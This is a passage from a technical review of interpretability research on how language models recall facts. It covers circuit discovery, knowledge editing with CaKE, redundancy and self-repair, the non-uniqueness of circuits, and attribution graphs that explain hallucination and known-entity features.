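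Ge and colleagues compare this resistance to confirmation bias and suggest that such circuits may indicate where knowledge is stored. Before editing, the circuits gave the true answers higher probabilities than the remaining parameters did. But a circuit they found using a grammar task showed the same resistance to false facts about animals, so the effect wasn't specific to the edited knowledge. The result may mean only that a working part of the model is harder to retrain than a part that has little to unlearn. It would be useful to test whether the circuits also resist new facts that don't contradict anything they have learned.

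### Swapping the intermediate step

Some of the researchers behind the knowledge circuits returned to two-step questions in *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025), which gives a more specific account of how models answer them and uses it to design a new way of editing. In this account, when a model is asked about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, it first works out "France" at the end of the words that describe the country. It then moves "France" and the relation "official currency" to the last position in the prompt, where later layers combine them to produce the answer.

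They tested this by changing the information at the last position. When they replaced the representation of "France" with one for "China", the answer should have changed to China's currency. These swaps succeeded 85 percent of the time in an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 97 percent in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Swaps that replaced the relation instead, changing "official currency" to "capital", succeeded only 55 to 56 percent of the time.

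This is better evidence than an overlap figure because it shows that the intermediate country can determine the final answer. The weaker results for relations suggest that the account is less complete for them. The swaps also changed the information at a position rather than the output of a particular circuit, so they don't show that the components that recall France's currency in a one-step question also recall it here.

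Yao, Fang and colleagues then examined questions that the models got wrong despite knowing both steps. They separated the questions where the model could use the second fact after reaching the intermediate entity from another starting point from those where it never could. To look for the intermediate entity at the last position, they patched activations into a separate prompt that decodes them. In Llama 3, they found the entity for 60 percent of the questions in the first group, 18 percent of those in the second, and 68 percent of those the model answered correctly.

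This suggests that the signal is often present but too weak in the first group, and that it usually fails to arrive in the second. Interventions supported this distinction, since strengthening the information already at a position tended to work better for the first group, while copying it from the end of the first step to the last position usually worked better for the second. The missing 32 percent among correct answers is harder to explain. The decoding may have failed, or the model may have answered some of those questions by another route, although the researchers tried to exclude shortcuts.

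### Editing with the circuit in mind

The three-stage account also predicts when an edit should fail. Yao, Fang and colleagues describe an edited MLP as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = Wx + g(x)\,\delta(x),$$

where $W$ is the original weight matrix, $\delta(x)$ is the change, and $g(x)$ is 1 when the input matches the subject of the edited fact and 0 otherwise. The change does nothing unless the subject is present when the computation reaches the edited layer. ROME edits early layers. If we change France's currency and then ask for the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, "France" may not appear until after the edited layer. WISE, another editing method, changes late layers, so it may act too late if the edited fact is the first step.

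As predicted, ROME did worse when the edited fact was the second step, and WISE did worse when it was the first. But this can't be the whole explanation. The change to Thierry Mugler's home country was a first-step edit, which should suit ROME, yet the model answered "China" when asked for a capital. Another first-step edit changed the citizenship of the baseball player Eddie Mathews from the United States to the United Kingdom. A model edited with MEMIT, which spreads a ROME-like change over several early layers, answered "Moscow" when asked for the capital of his country.

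Their own method, CaKE, trains the model to use the new fact as well as state it. If the fact is that a person is a citizen of Japan, some training examples state it directly. Others say that this person is wearing green and two other people are wearing red and blue, then ask for the citizenship of the person in green. A third type says that Japan appears on page 6 of a book and China on page 72, then asks which page shows the person's country. To answer "6", the model has to recall Japan and then match it to its page number.

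They tested the methods on MQuAKE, a set of two- to four-step questions that depend on edited facts. The table gives accuracy on individual steps and on whole questions for MQuAKE's main set of invented facts. LoRA here means fine-tuning a small set of added weights on plain statements of the new facts.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: single steps | Llama 3 8B: whole question | Qwen 2.5 7B: single steps | Qwen 2.5 7B: whole question |
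|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86.8% | 17.6% | 75.4% | 10.7% |
| MEMIT | 76.3% | 11.5% | 82.6% | 11.1% |
| WISE | 38.2% | 24.0% | 41.2% | 9.8% |
| LoRA | 66.0% | 27.6% | 35.1% | 24.9% |
| CaKE | 90.6% | 57.3% | 90.6% | 61.4% |

Mistakes on single steps explain only part of ROME's low score on whole questions. If a model got each step right 86.8 percent of the time, independently, it would get all four steps of the longest questions right 57 percent of the time. Models edited with ROME scored 17.6 percent across questions of all lengths. They could state the new facts but usually couldn't reason with them, so a correct answer to a direct question is weak evidence that an edit has changed the knowledge the model uses elsewhere.

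CaKE's improvement is large, but it doesn't show that finding a circuit helps researchers decide which weights to edit. CaKE applies LoRA to every layer and lets training determine what changes. The circuit analysis influenced only the training examples, and someone unaware of circuits might also have thought to give a model practice in using a new fact. A comparison with equally varied exercises, designed without the circuit analysis, would show how much it contributed. The advantage over plain LoRA is also smaller in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, where CaKE scored 65.4 percent and LoRA 53.2. On real facts that had changed over time, the larger model scored 94.6 percent with CaKE and 90.6 with LoRA.

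Yao, Fang and colleagues also checked for side effects. CaKE left the two smaller models' scores on four general benchmarks largely intact, while ROME lowered Qwen's score on common-sense questions from 82 to 73 percent. But these benchmarks could easily miss an error like the one about Windows Server. Questions about subjects closely related to the edited one would be a stricter check.

They did examine the edited models' activations on the question about Eddie Mathews. The signal for the intermediate country at the last position was stronger after a CaKE edit than after an edit with MEMIT or a related method, AlphaEdit, and only the CaKE-edited model answered "London". This fits their account, but it is a single example, and they only read the activations without changing them. They could test the account further by finding the circuit for citizenship before the edit and removing it afterwards.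 If the model then lost both "United Kingdom" and "London", but kept both when the circuit for an unrelated relation was removed instead, that would be good evidence that it uses the same circuit to apply the edited fact in one-step and two-step questions.

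## Redundant paths and rival circuits for the same fact

Removing a circuit shows whether a model needs it only if the model has no other way to reach the answer. Suppose that GPT-2 has two separate routes from "France" to "French", and that each adds 6 to the logit of "French". Suppose also that "German" is the only serious rival, and that the two words would be tied without either route. The probability of "French" then depends on which routes we leave in place:

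| Routes left in place | Probability of "French" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.999994 |
| A only | 0.9975 |
| B only | 0.9975 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

If we ablate one route at a time, both look unimportant. Removing A lowers the log-probability of "French" by about 0.0025, which is below every threshold that Yao and colleagues tried. ACDC would therefore delete whichever route it tested first. Removing the other route would then lower the log-probability by 0.69, so ACDC would keep it. The resulting circuit would do very well on the standalone test, but its contents would depend on the order in which ACDC tested the edges.

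The circuit could even be a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose B writes nothing as long as it detects A's output. In an ordinary run, A produces "French" and B adds nothing. But switching off A activates B, which then produces "French" on its own.

An interchange test would separate the two. If we replace A's output in the run on France with its output for Japan, B stays inactive and the answer changes to "Japanese". Doing the same with B's output changes nothing, because B was inactive in both runs. Cutting only the edge from A to the output would also reveal A's role, since B would still receive A's signal and stay inactive. A search over edges can therefore find a route that ablating whole heads would miss.

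### Self-repair

Backups somewhat like B exist in real models. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that start copying the right name when the heads that normally copy it are ablated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in factual recall in a seven-billion-parameter language model, using prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

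They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's output raises the answer's logit when it goes straight to the output matrix. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we might expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing output.

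This happened because later layers changed their behaviour. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. The late MLPs normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was ablated. On average, these changes made up for only part of the ablation's effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing in individual heads and on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as

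$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of "French", but replacing its output with one from unrelated text lowers that logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has then made up for $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

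Some of this repair has nothing to do with a second route. Before the output matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, $S$. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing else changes, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

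With an original logit of 15 and $S/S' = 1.02$, removing the head that added 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.21, because the 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect. But rescaling multiplies the logit of "German" by the same factor, so it does much less to preserve the gap between the two answers. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30 percent of self-repair.

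The type of ablation matters here too. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in a small Pythia model on the tokens where its direct effects were largest. Zero ablation shrank the residual stream on all of these tokens, and replacing the head's output with values from other text did so on 91 percent. Yao and colleagues used zero ablation, so their single-head ablations may be especially prone to this kind of repair.

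Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head, so we can't correct for it by, say, doubling every measured effect. Freezing the later components, including the scaling factor, at their ordinary values would show what a head contributes directly. To test whether its suspected backups can replace it, we could ablate them along with the head.

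### Primary and alternative paths for one fact

Most of this work concerns the end of recall, when attention heads bring the answer to the last position. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for redundancy at the start, while the layers are still enriching the subject. They searched for the set of layers that must process a name before the model can answer a question about it, which they call an attribute-computation path.

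Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". The search uses two kinds of patching:

1. **Lock.** Take the vectors at Merkel's name after some layer and reuse them at her name in every higher layer. If the model still answers "German", her name needs no further processing. The earliest layer for which this works is the limit for the search. In the example, it is layer 9.
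2. **Isolate.** Feed the original embedding of Merkel's name straight into the first layer of a candidate path, and pass each path layer's output directly to the next one. Give the layers in between their activations from "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". If the model still answers "German", it can do without those layers' processing of Merkel's name.
3. **Search greedily.** Start from the embedding and make the longest jump that keeps the answer. In the example, jumping to layer 5 gives "English", but jumping to layer 4 works. From there, the longest successful jump is to layer 8. Continue until the path reaches layer 9, or until locking the latest output is enough.

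This gives the primary path. To find an alternative, Hochman and colleagues removed the limit and let the search jump as far as the model's last layer. In each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), they tested 2,000 facts that the model recalled correctly.

| Measure | Llama: primary | Llama: alternative | Qwen: primary | Qwen: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average layer at which the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
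| Average length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Average skip, in layers | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Answer lost after overwriting the finished subject vector | 99.5% | 95.0% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Answer lost if only the finished subject vector is kept | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |

The search found an alternative to the primary path for 80.1 percent of facts in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen. For about a third of the facts, joining the start of the primary path to the end of the alternative gave another working path. Because the search was greedy and tried only two limits, there are probably more such paths.

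The results are better evidence of redundancy than of skipping. Two-thirds of Llama's primary paths skipped no layers, although 78.6 percent of Qwen's skipped at least one. The last row of the table also complicates the three-step account of recall. If the model only enriched the subject and then read the answer from the result, the subject's finished vector should usually have been enough. In roughly half of primary paths it wasn't, so later positions must also have needed information from the subject's earlier vectors.

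Hochman and colleagues treat the primary path as the one the model takes in an unmodified run. The locking test supports this because it leaves every layer up to the limit unchanged, so the ordinary run has also processed the name enough by that layer. The test doesn't show that higher layers contribute nothing when they can keep processing the name.

The case that the model uses the alternative paths is much weaker. To run one, the researchers may have to feed Merkel's raw embedding into a layer that normally receives a heavily processed vector, which the model never does by itself. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the deeper layers enrich the subject in an ordinary run or are "degenerate remnants of the training process".

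The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the intervention. When the researchers gave the skipped layers the latest vector from the path instead of activations for Bill Gates, the alternative paths' average end point in Llama moved from layer 13.93 to 17.73. The average for the primary paths barely changed, which is unsurprising given the fixed limit. The researchers suggest that the conflicting information about Gates forces the model to compute "German" earlier.

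These paths consist of whole layers acting on the subject, so two paths could still rely on the same mover heads to deliver the answer. But redundant paths make a high standalone score harder to interpret. A knowledge circuit could reach "German" through deeper layers that can retrieve the answer, even though the ordinary run had already retrieved it before reaching them. Hochman and colleagues also suggest that redundancy helps explain why the best place to edit a fact often isn't where tracing locates it.

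### How many circuits can fit the same behaviour

Researchers can list every circuit in a very small network, though not in a language model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit by itself and found that 85 reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly.

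They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each of its neurons. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total. So even a researcher who found the right circuit could not tell from this test which algorithm it was running.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons whose values matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They checked each match with an interchange test, which swaps values between runs to see whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 matches with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm. An interchange test can therefore rule out a silent backup and still leave several incompatible accounts of what the active components do.

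As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four gates. Language models learn many tasks, which might make them less ambiguous than these networks, but their size should have the opposite effect.

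Some of the 85 circuits may differ too little to count as rivals. Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that worked, even if some of its connections were unnecessary, so two circuits could differ by just one useless connection. Preferring smaller circuits would remove many of these duplicates. But the researchers report that simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

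Méloux and colleagues also ask whether we need a unique explanation at all. If the aim is to predict or control a model, several explanations may serve equally well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If the aim is to understand what the network is doing, they suggest stricter criteria, such as accounting for every internal state and giving a causal reason for leaving a component out, or requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. They acknowledge that a unique explanation may still be out of reach.

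Someone who wants a small subgraph that recalls official languages can accept any knowledge circuit that does so reliably. But to claim that the model uses a particular circuit, we need a reason to prefer that circuit to its rivals, such as evidence that it carries the answer in ordinary runs or can be used to predict the model's mistakes. A high standalone score is not enough to support this claim.

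### Circuits that change with the prompt

A researcher can also get a different circuit by changing the prompts. In the name-completion task, the circuit of 26 heads is supposed to find the repeated name, suppress it, and output the other one. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on prompts where this method should fail because both names are repeated. In one example, John and Mary go to a store, Mary is happy, and the prompt ends with "John gave a drink to", so the right answer is "Mary".

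GPT-2 small still gave "Mary" a higher probability than the wrong name, but by a smaller margin than on the usual prompts. The circuit's margin hardly shrank. The table gives the average margin, measured as the difference between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong names.

| Mentions of the right name | Model | Original circuit | Circuit rebuilt for these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | Not applicable |
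| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did well because of how the researchers ablated the rest of the model. The circuit includes paths that carry information from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but not the equivalent paths from the second "Mary". Ablation removes the "Mary" paths, so the circuit detects only the repeated "John" and suppresses it. In the full model, some of the heads that detect repetition attend about equally to both repeated names.

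Nainani and colleagues built new circuits for these prompts, which used the same 26 heads as the original circuit. They added only 10 edges to the original 110 for each extra mention of "Mary". The reuse is partly a result of their method, which built on the original circuit. But they also measured the effects of the model's other heads and found none important enough to add. The same heads seem to handle all three kinds of prompt, even though the original circuit explained two of them poorly.

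*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* argues that one task can involve several mechanisms, and first shows that a single circuit can hide such a mixture. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found on addition problems had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and -0.17 on questions about which object is in which box. A circuit found on the box questions scored 0.60 on those and 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. Only 28 percent of its edges were in both of the separate circuits, and most of the rest were in just one of them.

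The paper then looks for different mechanisms within a task. It compares circuits for 136 pairs of prompt variants, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three, and tests each circuit on the other variant's prompts. In 43 pairs, both circuits worked on both variants. In 86, only one did, and in seven, neither did. One circuit for the box questions had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about the first object in the list and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

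A failure to transfer doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. The circuit might lack only a few edges, like the name-completion circuit that needed paths from the second "Mary". The paper's test also counts only shortfalls, so a circuit that outscored the model would pass. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, but none of the four tasks was factual recall.

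The idea is plausible for facts, though. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found that a model recalls a fact by adding the contributions of several mechanisms. A model might also use different mechanisms for different countries. It could perhaps get "Japanese" from the form of the word "Japan", but it would have to recall that people in Brazil speak Portuguese. A single circuit for official languages might then combine a rule about word endings with a mechanism for recall.

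The paper's remedy is to score every edge on every prompt, group prompts with similar scores, and find a circuit for each group. This largely separated the variants in all seven pairs that failed in both directions. In the other pairs, the circuits for these groups weren't consistently more distinct than circuits for random groups. Applying the method to official languages would reveal whether prompts about Brazil and Japan fall into the same group, but a difference in edges alone wouldn't show whether the model recalls the two countries' languages differently.

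### Artefacts of sampling or views of one computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows that differences between circuits can be misleading. It studies a task in which the model copies a token that followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. The researchers used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with three runs per model for each of four token-frequency bands and a mixed condition. Circuits for rare and common tokens differed, and the rare-token circuits were larger in most of the models, which could easily have looked like specialization.

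But the circuits also differed when the researchers repeated the extraction with fresh prompts from the same band. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of edges appeared in all three runs. The circuits were still 99 to 102 percent as accurate on one another's prompts as on their own.

The differences may be artefacts of sampling, because some edges can stand in for one another and small changes in the prompts affect which ones ACDC keeps. Edges found for only one band gave an accuracy of zero by themselves, and just 1 to 2 percent of them appeared in all three runs. If the differences are artefacts, researchers should repeat the extraction and trust only the edges that recur. Edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

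Alternatively, each circuit may be a different view of one redundant computation. The unstable edges did help when the circuit was otherwise incomplete. In the largest model, the researchers began with the edges common to all five conditions and added those specific to one band. This raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others, so the benefit was not specific to rare or common tokens. Discarding these edges as noise would make the model's computation look less redundant than it is.

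The two readings are compatible. Chance seems to determine which of several interchangeable edges end up in a circuit, but those edges can still be real parts of the computation. Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced the model's accuracy to zero or almost zero, which suggests that they were variations on a shared mechanism. If they had been fully independent routes like A and B, the model could have used another one.

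The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six models where direct ablations had confirmed that the two tasks used different components, the tests found different circuits with different functions. This makes the negative result for token frequency more convincing, but copying random words may be more uniform than recalling facts.

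Yao and colleagues report one circuit for each relation, so we don't know how much their circuits would change from run to run. Repeating the extraction with different sets of facts and a different order of edges would show which parts are stable. If removing any one of the resulting circuits stops the model from recalling official languages, the circuits probably share an essential mechanism. If recall fails only when all of them are removed, the model has more than one route, and an interchange test on the intact model could show which one it normally uses.

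## Validating circuits built from learned features

Most of the circuits discussed so far treat each MLP as a single node, so they can't separate the computations inside it. Neurons are smaller units, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

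Some researchers therefore build circuits from features, which they find by training a second network on the model's activations. Only a few features are active on any token, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a way to connect these features into circuits, using an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), used the method to study Haiku's behaviour, including its recall of facts.

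Circuits built from learned features pose an extra validation problem because they describe a substitute for the model's MLPs, and the substitute might reach the same answer in a different way.

### A substitute for the MLPs

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector of activations from a few features, so it can show what the vector contains but not how an MLP computed it. A transcoder learns to imitate the MLP itself, by predicting the MLP's output from its input. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

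$$a^{l} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, x^{l}), \qquad \hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}\, a^{k}.$$

Here $x^l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$, $a^l$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^l$ is the estimate of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. Training reduces the gap between the estimate and the true output and penalizes activating many features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on a typical token.

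Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which chose the same next token as the original model on 50 percent of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so that easy tokens didn't inflate the score. But a replacement model that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

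The researchers therefore built a local replacement model for each prompt. They held the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original model's run. They also added error nodes, which supply the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's estimate. The local model then matches the original exactly on that prompt.

This match is not evidence that the features explain anything, because even a transcoder that always output zero would produce a perfect match, with the error nodes supplying everything. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder misses.

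The local model can also stop matching the original after an intervention. Suppose an MLP adds 10 to some quantity and the transcoder adds 7, so the error node adds the remaining 3. We then suppress an earlier feature, and the MLP's contribution falls to 4. If the transcoder's contribution falls to 1, the two models still agree, because the error node still adds 3. If the transcoder's contribution falls only to 6, the local model gives 9 where the original gives 4. Ameisen and colleagues call agreement under such changes mechanistic faithfulness.

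### Pruning the attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the parts of the local replacement model produce one output token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its direct effect on the target. With attention and normalization frozen, the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 2 to that feature.

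Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers kept only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically cut nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. They then scored the remaining graph for completeness, which reflects how much of the input to important nodes comes from features and tokens rather than errors. For one prompt about an acronym, a 236-node graph scored 0.87 and a 55-node graph scored 0.70.

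The diagrams in the papers are smaller still. The researchers grouped similar features by hand and left out parts they considered necessary but uninteresting, such as features that indicate a prompt is about arithmetic. They deliberately did not test whether the simplified diagrams were sufficient on their own, and diagrams missing necessary parts would presumably fail such a test. Other circuits of learned features have the same problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the sparse feature circuits researchers actually interpreted in earlier work had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

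*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction (how well a transcoder approximates each MLP's output) from replacement (how well the substitute as a whole matches the model). It argues that a good replacement should also respond to perturbations as the original does. A graph's scores can't show whether it does, so researchers have to intervene in the original model.

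### Predicting what an intervention will do

An attribution graph predicts which features and outputs will change if we alter a feature. To test a prediction, Ameisen and colleagues changed the feature's activation, inserted the resulting change into the original model's MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, and ran the later layers on the result. They kept attention patterns fixed at their original values.

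Some of these predictions can hardly fail. If the graph has a direct edge from feature A to feature B, the intervention repeats nearly the same linear calculation that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed". The real test is whether suppressing A also changes the model's answer and a later feature C that A affects only through B.

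The researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the actual effects with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is fairly strong, though some of the agreement may come from direct effects that were almost certain to match.

They also perturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way, then compared the changes in their activations. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. But the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Larger transcoders were slightly worse on this measure, even though they reconstructed the MLPs' outputs better.

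A cross-layer transcoder can also hide steps that the model takes. On a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen, a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer had a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it gets the mechanism wrong if the original model builds up the signal over several layers.

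The researchers often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its normal activation to change the answer, so the size of the effect overstates how much the feature normally contributes. If a feature normally adds 2 to the logit of "Austin", setting it to zero removes 2, but multiplying it by -5 lowers the logit by 12. A changed answer would still show that the feature can influence the model in the predicted direction. The researchers also typically chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

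### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used these tests on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". They wanted to find out whether Haiku first identifies Texas or has simply learned to associate Dallas with Austin.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated features that promote naming a capital. These two paths combined to favor "Austin". "Dallas" features also had direct positive connections to "Austin" features, bypassing the "Texas" features.

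Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and made the model answer with other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but not those for Texas. Directly inhibiting the features for naming a capital made the model answer with something other than a capital.

In the most informative test, the researchers changed the intermediate step from "Texas" to "California". They took "California" features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, activated them in the Dallas prompt, and inhibited the "Texas" features. The model answered "Sacramento". If the shortcut from Dallas alone had determined the answer, the model should still have answered "Austin".

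This resembles the interchange tests on two-step questions in *CaKE*, but it replaces a named concept rather than all the information at a position. It is good evidence that an intermediate state can determine Haiku's answer. It doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributes, because whether the new state can overcome the shortcut depends on the strength of the swap. Some swaps needed larger activations, notably those that replaced Texas with somewhere other than a US state. A stricter test would insert the "California" features at the same strength they have in the Oakland prompt and repeat this for many pairs of cities.

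Like the swaps in *CaKE*, the Dallas result doesn't show that Haiku reuses the circuit for a one-step question such as "The capital of Texas is".

### How recognising a name can cause a hallucination

In the head-level account of hallucination, a mover head is missing or carries the wrong information. Lindsey and colleagues studied why a model tries to answer in the first place when it doesn't know the fact. They asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, and it said it could not find a record of him. When asked the same about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

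They propose the following mechanism:

1. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate "can't answer" features. Declining is therefore the default.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, it activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit both of these groups.
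4. With the default suppressed, the features that promote an answer determine what the model says.

If the mechanism is right, activating the "known answer" features for Batkin should produce a hallucination. It did, and the model named a seemingly random sport. Inhibiting the same features for Jordan sometimes made the model give words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

A naturally occurring hallucination also fits the account. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a well-known paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active, and substantially inhibiting them made the model decline to answer. Recognizing Karpathy's name seems to have led the model to answer as if it could name one of his papers.

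Some predictions failed. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required activations much higher than normal. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The account explains why Haiku gives an answer, but not why it gives a particular wrong one. For Karpathy, the model still had to select a paper, perhaps using what it had learned about his field. The account also may not apply to GPT-2, because Haiku's tendency to decline seems to come from its later training as an assistant. When the researchers gave Haiku a sentence about Batkin to complete, without the conversation format, it answered "Pickleball".

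### Known and unknown entities in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, whose weights are public. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that separated the two groups, scoring each feature $j$ by

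$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}},$$

where $f_j$ is the share of entities in a group on which the feature is active. To find a general feature rather than one for, say, basketball players, they chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Joordan" but not on "Michael Jordan".

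They tested these features on 100 questions about unknown entities, with ten random features as a comparison. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the two-billion-parameter Gemma model decline almost every question. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it made the model invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

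These interventions were also very strong, with the added vector about twice as large as the residual stream. The researchers' other test avoids this problem by altering every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none can write in the unknown-entity direction. Refusals fell considerably, which is evidence that the model needs this direction to refuse, whereas strengthening the feature shows only that it can cause a refusal.

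Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the base version of Gemma 2, which had not been trained as an assistant, but the same features influenced refusals in the chat version. A model might therefore learn to distinguish familiar names before it learns how to respond to unfamiliar ones.

Strengthening the unknown-entity feature also made attribute-extraction heads, which recall facts about an entity, pay less attention to the entity's name. These heads do much the same job as the mover heads in a knowledge circuit, so a failure to recognize a name could make a working mover head look faulty. To test this, researchers could find wrong answers in which a mover head pays too little attention to the subject, remove the unknown-entity direction, and check whether the attention recovers and the model answers correctly.

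Lindsey and colleagues say their results corroborate this work. The agreement is encouraging because the two groups used different models and kinds of features. But the attribution graphs could not have revealed the effect on attention, because the method holds attention patterns fixed.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they say they explained only a small fraction of the mechanism. They present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, so we can't infer from them how often Haiku answers two-step questions through an intermediate entity. The prompts that gave insight may also be the ones with the simplest mechanisms.

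The most serious omission for factual recall is that the graphs don't explain attention patterns. If a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph shows that "Sally" in the prompt led to "Sally" in the output, but not why the model attended to it. Nor would a graph show why a mover head attends to one subject rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added these explanations to the graphs.

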